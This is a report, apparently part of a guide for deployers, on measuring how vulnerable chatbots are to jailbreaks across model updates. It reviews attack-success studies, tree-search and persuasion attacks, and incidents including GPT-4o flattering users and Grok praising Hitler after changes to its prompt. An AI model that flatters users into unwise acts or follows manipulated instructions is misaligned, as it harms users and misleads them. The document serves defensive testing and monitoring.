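The problem should be smaller for a scan of single prompts than for a simulated task with invented files and tools. If the bank copies a jailbreak word for word from a real conversation and sends it through the same assistant, the model cannot distinguish the copy from the original. If it refuses the copy because it looks like a test, it will also refuse the attacker. This is less certain for prompts that no customer would write, and the bank could put the two kinds in separate slices. If the ASR falls after an update only on the artificial prompts, one possible explanation is that the model has become better at recognizing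 tests.

For agents, a comparison with real use is more informative, so OpenAI's researchers have started to track the gap between test and production behaviour. The bank could similarly have people label a sample of real conversations in which customers tried to misuse the assistant, then compare the failure rate with the scan's result for similar attacks. If the scan's result improves from one version to the next but the rate in real conversations does not, the bank should doubt the scan.

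## Measured changes in vulnerability across model updates

Most published measurements of changing vulnerability compare one named release with the next, such as GPT-4o with GPT-5. These comparisons suggest what could happen when the bank moves its assistant to a newer model. A deployer who keeps the same model name would learn more from repeated scans of one live endpoint, but researchers seem to have published far fewer of those.

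### Early comparisons of ChatGPT models

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. Their paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, became known for a drop in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers, from 84% to 51% in three months. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites this drop as evidence that testing a model once at release is not enough. The June version did better on safety. When the researchers put 100 sensitive questions inside a well-known jailbreak, the March version of GPT-4 answered 78 of them and the June version answered 31, a difference far too large to be noise.

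The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. By June, for example, the models had begun to put formatting marks around their code, so an automatic check rejected code that might have run without them. The distinction matters less for a safety scan, because an attacker benefits when a model gives a harmful answer it used to refuse, whether the model has lost a capability or only changed its behaviour.

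Other early studies focused on jailbreaks. In *Do Anything Now* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues tested three snapshots of GPT-3.5 with jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, and the newest snapshot blocked many that had worked before. In *Robustness Over Time* (2023), Liu, Cong and colleagues found that a later version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on tests of misclassification and hallucination.

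*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated its tests every two weeks, but its judge was unreliable. When Huang and colleagues applied the same judging method to their 330 hand-labelled responses, it identified nearly all the successful attacks, but only 24% of the responses it marked as successful were. It tended to count any response that wasn't a refusal as a success, so a trend based on it mostly shows how often a model answers instead of refusing. Newer models have since replaced the ones in all these studies, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

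### The same prompts on successive releases

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four pairs of multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Twenty-six red teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text only, and each had a counterpart that expressed the same request partly through an image. People rated each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 without knowing which model had written it, producing 82,256 ratings across two phases.

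| Earlier and later model | ASR, text only | ASR, with an image | ASR, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% | 9% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% | 62% → 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% | 39% → 34% |

The GPT models' overall rise came entirely from the prompts with images. With 363 prompts of each kind, the rise on prompts with images was 18 points (95% interval about 13 to 23), while the four-point fall on text prompts could be due to chance. If the bank's assistant accepts photographs but the bank scans it only with text, the bank would miss a regression like this one.

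Human ratings avoid the errors of an automated judge, but the raters changed, from 17 people in the first phase to 12 in the second. A stricter second group could have exaggerated the rises for GPT and Claude. But it would also have raised the figures for Pixtral and Qwen, which fell, so a change in strictness can't explain the whole pattern. Ford and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences in strictness between raters. Its results broadly agree with the table, although the fitting procedure did not fully converge.

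The paper also reports inconsistent figures for the first phase. Its results section gives GPT-4o an ASR of 4.3% on text prompts, while its appendix gives 30%. The table above uses the appendix figures, which match the changes that Ford and colleagues report. With the figures from the results section, the rises for GPT and Claude would be larger, and Qwen's fall would disappear. Some of the pairs are also not straightforward updates. Pixtral Large, for example, is bigger than Pixtral 12B, so the difference in their results may partly reflect size.

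Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, compared four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models, released between 2024 and 2026. In the simplest of several tests, each model answered the same 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, once. A small Llama model judged the answers and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful and not a refusal. The attack success rate was 5.2% for both Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, 11.3% for Gemma 3 and 4.6% for Gemma 4.

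Mitra reports no intervals for this test, but the sample size is enough to calculate them. The 95% interval is about 2 to 10 points for the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, and about 3 to 10 points for the fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. The p-values are roughly 0.002 and 0.0005, and both remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all six pairs of models. Since the prompts, judge and settings stayed the same, this is good evidence that one generation of a model family can be easier to misuse than the generations before and after it.

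The main weakness of this measurement is the small judge model. Mitra had a larger Llama model review 46 responses that the small judge had classified as harmful, and it agreed on only 34 of them. It confirmed 18 of 21 verdicts on cybercrime but only 5 of 10 on copyright. If the small judge made more of these mistakes on Gemma 3's responses than on the other models', part of the measured rise comes from judging errors.

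### Attacks adapted to each model

An attacker who fails with a stored prompt can try to improve it. Mitra's main experiment imitates this with an evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly changes attacks and keeps the most successful one for each combination of technique and harm category. Mitra ran the search three times against each model, with different random seeds.

| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
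|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, 400 unmodified prompts | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| ASR, evolved attacks | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| ASR, evolved attacks on cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| ASR, evolved attacks on misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Evolved attacks that the model did not refuse | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

The evolved attacks succeeded far more often than the unmodified prompts, but Gemma 3 was again the most vulnerable generation and Gemma 4 the least. All three searches against Gemma 3 produced a higher ASR than any search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Even so, Mitra does not claim statistical significance. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and a two-sided permutation test counts both the observed split and its mirror image, so its p-value cannot be lower than 2/20, or 0.10.

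An earlier version of the paper claimed statistical significance, with p-values of about 0.03. In the November 2026 revision, Mitra withdraws those p-values and explains that a software error produced them. The revision also changes the definition of success. The earlier version counted every response that wasn't a refusal, which gives the much higher figures in the last row. The four generations rank the same under both definitions.

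The ranking does not hold in every category. Successful cybercrime attacks nearly disappeared with Gemma 4, but its ASR for misinformation was about seven times that of Gemma 1. The ratio is uncertain because Gemma 4's misinformation result varied greatly between searches. A deployer who worried mainly about misinformation might still have been better off with one of the first two generations.

Attacks evolved against one generation rarely worked on another, with an ASR of 1.4% to 7.9%. If a deployer had saved all its evolved attacks on Gemma 2 and replayed them on Gemma 3, its ASR would have fallen from 19% to between 4.5% and 6.7%, even though a new search would have reached 33.7%. This frozen suite would have shown a large improvement when the model had actually become easier to attack. The 400 unmodified prompts, which nobody had adapted to either model, showed the rise. A frozen suite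 should therefore include plenty of prompts that weren't chosen for succeeding against one particular model.

Mitra suggests that Gemma 3 may have regressed because it was the first generation to process images, which required changes that could have disturbed its safety training on text. Gemma 4 also processes images, so processing images alone does not make a model less safe. Mitra acknowledges that the data also fit other explanations, such as a different mix of training data. The models grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better safety training from the effect of size.

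Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, made a much larger comparison of three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The study tested each model with two automated attacks: TAP, the tree search described earlier, and PAP, which rewrites a request once to make it more persuasive and doesn't adapt to the model's answer. Five models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and a response counted as harmful only if at least four agreed.

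| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 7,826 attempts | 667 (8.5%) | 393 (5.0%) | 685 (8.8%) |
| Persuasion, 7,826 attempts | 235 (3.0%) | 33 (0.4%) | 597 (7.6%) |
| Both attacks together | 902 (5.76%) | 426 (2.72%) | 1,282 (8.19%) |
| Both attacks, if all five judges must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, had the highest attack success rate (ASR), about three times that of Fable 5. The 95% interval for this increase is 4.8 to 6.2 percentage points, even when the two attempts at each request are counted as one observation. Fable 5 had the lowest ASR regardless of how many judges had to agree. The order of the other two is less certain, because Opus 4.8 had the highest ASR when only one or two judges had to agree.

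Noise can't explain a difference that large, but a change in the test might. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer model to write the attacks. A better attacker would raise the ASR even if the target had stayed the same. Franco offers several reasons to think that this explains only part of the rise:

- The old and new attackers are similar in size and come from the same family of models.
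- A better attacker should not make a model look safer, yet the ASR of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.
- A better attacker should help about equally with both kinds of attack, yet the ASR rose 18-fold under persuasion and much less under tree search.

The child-safety result shows that Fable 5.1 differs from Fable 5 in at least one category, but it is little evidence about the other nine. The argument from the two kinds of attack is weaker, because writing one persuasive message is a different skill from steering a search, and a new attacker could easily improve more at one than the other. Franco also writes that the difference under tree search is "exactly zero" among prompts that the models answered, but the paper's figures are 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The 95% interval for that difference is about 1 to 3.6 points.

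The program that guided the tree search also changed, which may have favoured Fable 5.1. The judges saw only responses that this program had flagged. They confirmed 94% of those from Fable 5.1 but only 60% from Fable 5, which may mean that the new program was stricter and missed some real successes.

Under persuasion, the count rose from 33 to 597, and the attacker would have to have improved extraordinarily to account for the whole increase. Franco reasonably concludes that the direction of the change is defensible but its exact size is not. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the size.

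In the child-safety category, the total also hid opposite changes in vulnerability to two attack methods. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, successful attacks fell from 76 to 41 under tree search and rose from 1 to 34 under persuasion. A team that tracked only the combined count, which went from 77 to 75, would have reported no change.

### Fewer refusals or weaker safeguards

A newer model can have a higher ASR simply because it refuses less often. In Franco's study, Opus 4.8 answered 91% of the attack prompts, Fable 5 answered 56% and Fable 5.1 answered 76%.

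| ASR among answered prompts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

When Fable 5 replied, tree search succeeded against it nearly as often as against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from declining to reply, whereas under persuasion the models differed in what their replies said.

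For the bank, the rate over all prompts is still the better measure of risk, because a refusal protects customers just as well as a safe answer does. The rate among answered prompts helps the bank explain a change it has already found. If the ASR rises because the model now answers more prompts of every kind, the provider may have been trying to reduce unnecessary refusals. If it rises among prompts that both versions answered, a safeguard has probably weakened.

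Some of the missing answers may also have been technical failures. Franco sent the requests through a hosted gateway and treated every empty response as a failed attack. If many of Fable 5's empty responses came from timeouts or other errors, its real ASR was higher than 2.72%. The persuasion result would still hold, because the gap among answered prompts is nearly nine points.

Ford and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave substantially fewer outright refusals than their predecessors and had a higher attack success rate. They couldn't tell from outside whether the companies had changed their training, their filters or something else.

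Refusals alone are a poor substitute for the ASR, however. In Mitra's data, counting every non-refusal as a success overstated harmful results by a factor of two to three for attacks evolved against the model itself, and by six to sixteen for attacks carried over from another generation, because many of the answers were relevant but harmless. Counting refusals can also miss harmful answers. When Franco read a sample of confirmed successes against Fable 5.1, about a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content. A judge that looks only for an opening refusal would mark those responses as safe. Mitra recommends publishing both rates and stating which one is the ASR, and the bank could easily do the same in its own records.

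### One endpoint from day to day

All the recent studies above compare different named models. GardenBench is closer to what a deployer needs because it repeatedly sends the same questions to the same model names, although it measures ordinary ability, not safety. Its roughly 100 short tasks include identifying birds, decoding ciphers and reading transit maps, and a program marks each response right or wrong against a stored answer. Most of the 16 models are tested every day, and some of the more expensive ones less often. A complete run costs less than $50.

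In a July 2026 trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score peaked at almost 75% on 26 July and dropped slightly the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after deployment. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the change may have caused the drop.

The timing fits, but there are several reasons for doubt. A record score is usually partly luck, so the next day's score tends to be lower even if nothing has changed. The benchmark averages the scores of 11 groups of tasks. In a group of ten tasks, one different answer moves the overall score by 0.9 points, so four or five such changes could account for a drop of about four points. GPT-5.6 Sol's score had also been among the more variable ones throughout the trial. With many models tested over nine days, it would be surprising if none of them scored unusually low shortly before an announcement.

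The later results don't support a lasting decline. From 17 to 31 August, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73%, close to its July record. OpenAI may have corrected a temporary fault in between, or there may have been no fault. Several runs on each day would have helped show how much of the drop was noise.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also saw scores rise and fall throughout August, which they take as a sign that models may both improve and degrade after deployment. Noise is a simpler explanation. The two models with the largest swings, DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can't process images, so they were tested on only about 35 of the tasks, in four groups. For them, one changed answer in a group of ten moves the score by 2.5 points. Real changes should also be uncommon over so short a period. At the average rate in the 2025 logprob study, 0.86 large changes per endpoint per year, an endpoint has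 only about a 3.5% chance of a large change in 15 days.

A daily series of ASRs would face the same difficulties, and it would also rely on an imperfect judge and risk having the provider suspend the account. It would have to run for months to catch even one or two real changes, which may be why such series are so rare. For a deployer on a fixed model name, the best available evidence is indirect. Endpoints do change without notice, and new releases sometimes have weaker safeguards, but no published series shows how often an unannounced change makes a model easier to misuse.

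### Whether newer versions are safer

The next table shows the overall change in ASR for nine pairs of models. The figures for Gemma come from the 400 unmodified prompts. The intervals assume the prompts are independent, except for the Anthropic models, where each pair of attempts counts as one observation.

| Earlier and later model | Change in ASR | 95% interval | Larger than noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
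| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | +8 points | 4 to 12 | Yes, a rise |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +10 | 6 to 14 | Yes, a rise |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | −7 | −12 to −2 | Probably, a fall |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | −5 | −10 to 0 | Unclear |
| Gemma 1 → Gemma 2 | 0 | −3 to 3 | No |
| Gemma 2 → Gemma 3 | +6 | 2 to 10 | Yes, a rise |
| Gemma 3 → Gemma 4 | −7 | −10 to −3 | Yes, a fall |
| Opus 4.8 → Fable 5 | −3.0 | −3.7 to −2.4 | Yes, a fall |
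| Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | +5.5 | 4.8 to 6.2 | Yes, a rise |

Each text prompt in Ford and colleagues' set is paired with an image version. If the two prompts in a pair nearly always gave the same result, the intervals in the first four rows would be up to 40% wider. Pixtral's fall would then be as doubtful as Qwen's, but the rises for GPT and Claude would remain.

This is strong evidence against the idea that every new version is safer than the last. Each rise might have some other cause, such as different raters, judging errors or a better attacker. But these problems affect different studies, and all of them would have to be serious to account for every rise. The Gemma result alone is a counterexample, since its prompts and judge stayed the same.

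The table can't show how often updates in general weaken safety. Three teams chose these models, several pairs differ in size or product line as well as age, and a study that finds a surprising regression probably gets more attention than one that finds steady progress.

Huang and colleagues provide the best support for steady progress. They tested four Llama models and eight GPT models with 11 published attack methods and 60 harmful questions, and used a small version of their own judge to score the responses. Attack success rates generally fell from older to newer models, especially within the same family. With 60 questions, a 30% success rate for one method on one model has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single comparison.

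Huang and colleagues also found that small models sometimes resisted an attack only because they couldn't follow its complicated instructions. Their off-topic answers didn't count as successful attacks. More capable models lose this protection, which makes the falling trend more impressive. A provider could therefore raise the ASR just by making a model better at following instructions, without changing its safety training.

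The two sets of findings are compatible, because a family of models can become harder to attack over several years even if some releases are worse than the ones before. Vulnerability also depends on the kind of attack. Developers can train against published methods, and Franco's results suggest that Anthropic has largely blocked some of the older ones. In 46,956 attempts on each model, six fixed ways of disguising a request succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times against Fable 5 (0.04%), compared with 5.0% to 8.8% for tree search. Franco did not try the fixed disguises on Fable 5.1, so the measured rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 comes only from attacks that rewrite each request.

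Not every developer has blocked attacks that reuse the same text. *Security Stress Test*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that one such text can get harmful answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to many different requests. DeepSeek released the model's weights, so it can't repair the copies that other people already run. When a deployer hosts such a model, nobody else can change it unannounced, but any weakness will last until the deployer replaces the model or adds filters.

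The bank should therefore scan a new release before switching to it, even if the provider describes it as safer. The earlier formula for an unpaired test gives the number of prompts each scan needs to detect a rise with 80% power: about 190 for a rise like the one between the two Claude Sonnet models, 270 for Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, 330 for Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, and 430 for GPT-4o to GPT-5. If the bank compared only the totals, its suite of 200 prompts would reach that power only for the Claude Sonnet rise.

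## Regressions that reached users, and how to confirm and respond to one

Without a published series of scans on a live model, the best evidence about bad updates comes from companies' reports of their own. OpenAI and xAI reported safety failures, in which their chatbots began to give harmful or manipulated answers. Anthropic reported drops in quality, such as worse code, but testing missed them for reasons that could just as easily make it miss weakened refusals.

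### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

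Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety evaluations that could block the release, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and a trial with a small number of users. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some of the staff testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the automated results looked good and the trial users liked it. The users' approval was weak evidence, since people tend to like a model that flatters them.

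OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it. The company saw the problem after two days of watching user feedback and internal signals. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April as a stopgap and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

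### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. In February 2025, an employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that the employee had not asked anyone for approval. Users could read the system prompt at the time and found the instruction, and xAI removed it.

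On 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Users noticed this regression too, and it lasted a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

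The third fault began late on 7 July, when an update to the code around the bot added outdated instructions, including not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes unprovoked. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account, in which staff noticed the responses on the morning of 8 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

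Willison (2025) looked for the offending instructions in the public history of Grok's prompts but did not find them, because xAI updated the public copy by hand. A deployer who watched that copy for changes would have missed them too. Willison also reports that the programmer Ian Bicking doubted a small prompt change could push other companies' models into such behaviour. If he is right, deleting the instructions removed the trigger but left a weakness in the model.

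Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which made it easy to manipulate. This fault is the closest of those described here to what a safety scan measures.

### Anthropic's serving bugs

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how three bugs in the company's serving software made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Models | Began | Ended |
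|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix began 4 September and reached every platform by 18 September |
| Stray characters appeared, such as Thai in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September |

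The first bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Two days later, in the worst hour, it affected 16%. The third bug appeared when Anthropic, in an attempted repair, removed a workaround it had added in December 2024 for a related problem. This exposed a deeper fault that occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

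Anthropic's checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a first release to a small group. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. It blames noisy evaluations in particular. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer can miss it. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most affected conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback.

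### Claude Code's changes

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In March and April 2026, three changes to the product made it worse while the API stayed the same, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It told users about the change and reversed it on 7 April after they complained. On 26 March, it shipped a change to improve efficiency. If a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the system was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less access to the reasoning behind its approach. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April, it instructed Claude to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Together with other prompt changes, this instruction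 made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The forgetting bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Several weeks of testing the length limit had shown no regression. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

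InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes customer Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. The symptoms match those in Anthropic's report, though the report doesn't confirm everything in the audit.

### What a repeated scan would have caught

The next table applies the earlier formula for short-lived faults to a weekly scan, dividing each fault's duration by the interval between scans. The last column lists what the scan would have needed to detect the fault at all.

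| Fault | Time live | Chance that a weekly scan runs during it | What the scan would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | A few hours | Under 5% | Ordinary questions, sent to the bot on X |
| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | 10% | Hostile posts for the bot on X to answer |
| Opus 4.1, stray characters | 56.5 hours | 34% | Many requests, and a check for odd text |
| Claude Code, length limit | 4 days | 57% | About 1,000 coding tasks in the product |
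| GPT-4o, sycophancy | About 5 days | 71% | Users who propose something unwise |
| Claude Code, forgotten reasoning | 15 days | 100% | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Sonnet 4, wrong servers | At least 30 days | 100% | A very large number of requests |

The time for Opus 4.1 comes from an Anthropic notice that Willison quotes. Even a nightly scan could easily have come too late for the Grok faults. Users noticed the May fault within hours because thousands of them were reading Grok's answers. No affordable scan can match that many readers at spotting a fault that anyone can see.

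The GPT-4o case shows how a scan can run at the right time and still miss the regression. The bank's attack suite contains prompts from people asking for help with fraud, and a sycophantic model may refuse these as firmly as before. To catch this regression, the bank would need prompts in which customers say they are about to put their savings into an obvious scam, and a judge that marks encouragement as unsafe. A team can write such prompts only after someone has thought of the failure, so it makes sense to add a few after every published incident.

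Partial faults are also hard to detect because they can barely change the overall ASR. Suppose a fault like the one in Sonnet 4 had weakened refusals, so that attacks succeeded 50% of the time on the wrong servers and 10% elsewhere. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall ASR would be 10.3%. By the earlier formula for an unpaired test, each scan would need about 140,000 prompts to detect that rise. In the worst hour the ASR would be 16.4%, which a scan of several hundred prompts could detect if it ran during that hour.

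The bank shouldn't dismiss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, because heavy users send many requests and are more likely to encounter it. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the first, so a user could get bad answers for a whole conversation. The bank therefore learns little more about the servers from ten turns of a multi-turn attack than from one.

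A scan of the bare API would have missed all three Claude Code changes and at least the July change to Grok, because these changes were in the products built around the models. The bank can cover such changes in its own assistant by scanning the finished product.

### From an alarm to a diagnosis

In this invented example, the bank releases a new version of its assistant on a Wednesday, with a newer pinned model and a shorter system prompt meant to make answers briefer. The bank had scanned the new model before release and found no rise in unsafe responses, but that scan used the old system prompt. On Sunday, the weekly scan of 700 prompts finds 105 unsafe responses (15%), up from 70 (10%) a week earlier. Fifty-five prompts that got safe responses the week before now get unsafe ones, and 20 have changed from unsafe to safe. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.0001, so run-to-run noise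 is very unlikely to explain the rise.

The team first looks for errors in the test, because these take little effort to check. It confirms that the prompts, settings and scanning tool version match the last scan, and that no more requests failed than usual. It also checks that the judge still gives its usual verdicts on the calibration set of stored responses, and that the model identifier is the expected one.

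Next, the team reruns the 55 newly unsafe prompts on the current assistant, and 40 succeed again. The 15 failures don't show that part of the problem has gone away, because the team picked these prompts for having just succeeded, and some had succeeded by luck. When such prompts run again, their results tend to fall back towards their usual rate, an effect called regression to the mean. About 20 of the 55 were probably lucky, since 20 prompts flipped the other way. If the lucky ones succeed half the time, about ten will fail in the rerun even though nothing has changed.

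The remedy is to run the same 55 prompts on the old assistant as well, where ten succeed. All 55 had been safe a week earlier, so this is regression to the mean in the other direction. The fair comparison is between 40 successes on the new assistant and ten on the old, which shows that the safety regression is real.

The bank also needs new data to estimate the size of the rise, because a scan that triggers an alarm tends to exaggerate it. In the earlier example of daily scans, 21 unsafe responses in 100 triggered the alarm. If the true ASR had risen from 10% to 15%, every scan that triggered the alarm would have shown a rise of at least 11 points rather than 5. The bank therefore writes 400 new prompts in the same categories. It does not select them based on their results, so selection does not bias the estimate. On these prompts, the ASR is 10% for the old assistant and 17% for the new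 one.

The older pinned model is still online, so the team puts it into the current assistant and changes nothing else. The ASR falls to 10.5%. This suggests that the provider's new model caused the regression, but the team also tests the new model with the old system prompt.

| ASR on 400 fresh prompts | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 10.5% |
| New model | 11% | 17% |

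Neither change has much effect alone, but together they add seven points, which is why the scan before release found nothing. This is also a reason to start with the faulty system and undo one change at a time. A team that started with the old system and added each change separately would have ruled out both.

The combined effect is (17 − 11) − (10.5 − 10), or 5.5 points. If these prompts vary from run to run as much as the example suite in the section on noise, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each additional layer doubles the number of combinations, so the bank would have to test only the most plausible ones.

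Somebody also has to read the flipped responses. Of the 55 that triggered the alarm, 41 contain something the assistant should have refused, nine are borderline and five are errors by the judge. Most of the 41 are short, direct answers. The team then removes lines from the new prompt one at a time, as Anthropic did with Claude Code and xAI did with Grok. Removing the line "Answer in under 80 words and leave out warnings" lowers the ASR on the fresh prompts to 11%. The line apparently leads the new model to skip the explanation it would otherwise give when it refuses.

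Apart from the line-by-line tests, the investigation used about 1,700 requests, as many as two and a half weekly scans. It was simple because the bank had made both changes and could undo them. If the provider changes something behind a pinned name, the bank has no old version to run. If the older pinned models also showed a rise, that would suggest the cause was in a shared layer, such as a filter. The bank could also test the same model on another cloud platform. Two of Anthropic's three bugs did not affect other companies' platforms, and the third, which misrouted requests, affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform.

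Some investigations don't find one clear cause. In October 2025, OpenAI looked into complaints that its programming agent Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no conclusive large fault, only gradual shifts in behaviour and several smaller problems. The bank may have to respond to a rise in ASR before it knows the cause.

### Responses and their costs

In the example, the bank can delete one line from its system prompt and accept somewhat longer answers. Undoing its own change is usually the easiest response, as long as the bank has stored the old configuration.

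If the fault is in the new model, the bank can stay on the old one. It then misses whatever the new model does better, including any improved resistance to attacks, and it can stay only until the provider retires the old version. The bank should use that time to test other models. Rolling back after release is harder than never switching, because other parts of the product may already depend on the new model. OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o, partly to avoid causing new problems.

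A filter can be quick to add, but it affects ordinary customers. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are attempts at misuse and 17 of them succeed. A filter that catches 80% of harmful answers would stop about 14. If it also wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary conversations, it would interrupt about 2,000, or nearly 150 for each harmful answer it stops. That many interruptions may be acceptable to prevent harmful answers about self-harm, but not to prevent mildly offensive language. The bank can reduce them by applying the filter only to the affected topics.

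Restricting a feature is more drastic and more certain to work. xAI disabled Grok's replies on X while it looked for the cause. If only attacks with images had become more successful, for example, the bank could turn off photo uploads and send customers who need them to staff. The drawbacks are the lost service and the extra work.

The bank should report a provider-side fault even if it has already protected itself. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the Claude Code problems. A good report includes the prompts, the responses before and after, the times and the model identifier. The provider may need these details because its own engineers may not have permission to read the conversations. Reporting takes little effort, but the bank may not get an answer. The logprob researchers contacted four providers about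 suspected changes, and none confirmed a cause.

However the bank responds to a regression, it should scan again afterwards, even when the provider announces a fix. InfoQ reports that one Claude Code user still found the length instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal.

### Contracts and release gates

The bank's example would have ended before release if the bank had tested the new model and the new prompt together. Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure for this in *Test Before You Deploy*, with three parts:

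- A production contract states what the system must do, with a measurable limit for each requirement.
- A test suite groups prompts by the risk they represent.
- A compatibility gate compares each group's result with the contract and holds back the update for review if any requirement fails.

A sample contract for an assistant that writes code requires more than 95% of database tests to pass, every JSON output to have the right format, and no security violations. When an update fails these requirements, the team can adapt its prompts, revise the workflow or switch to a fallback, and then test again.

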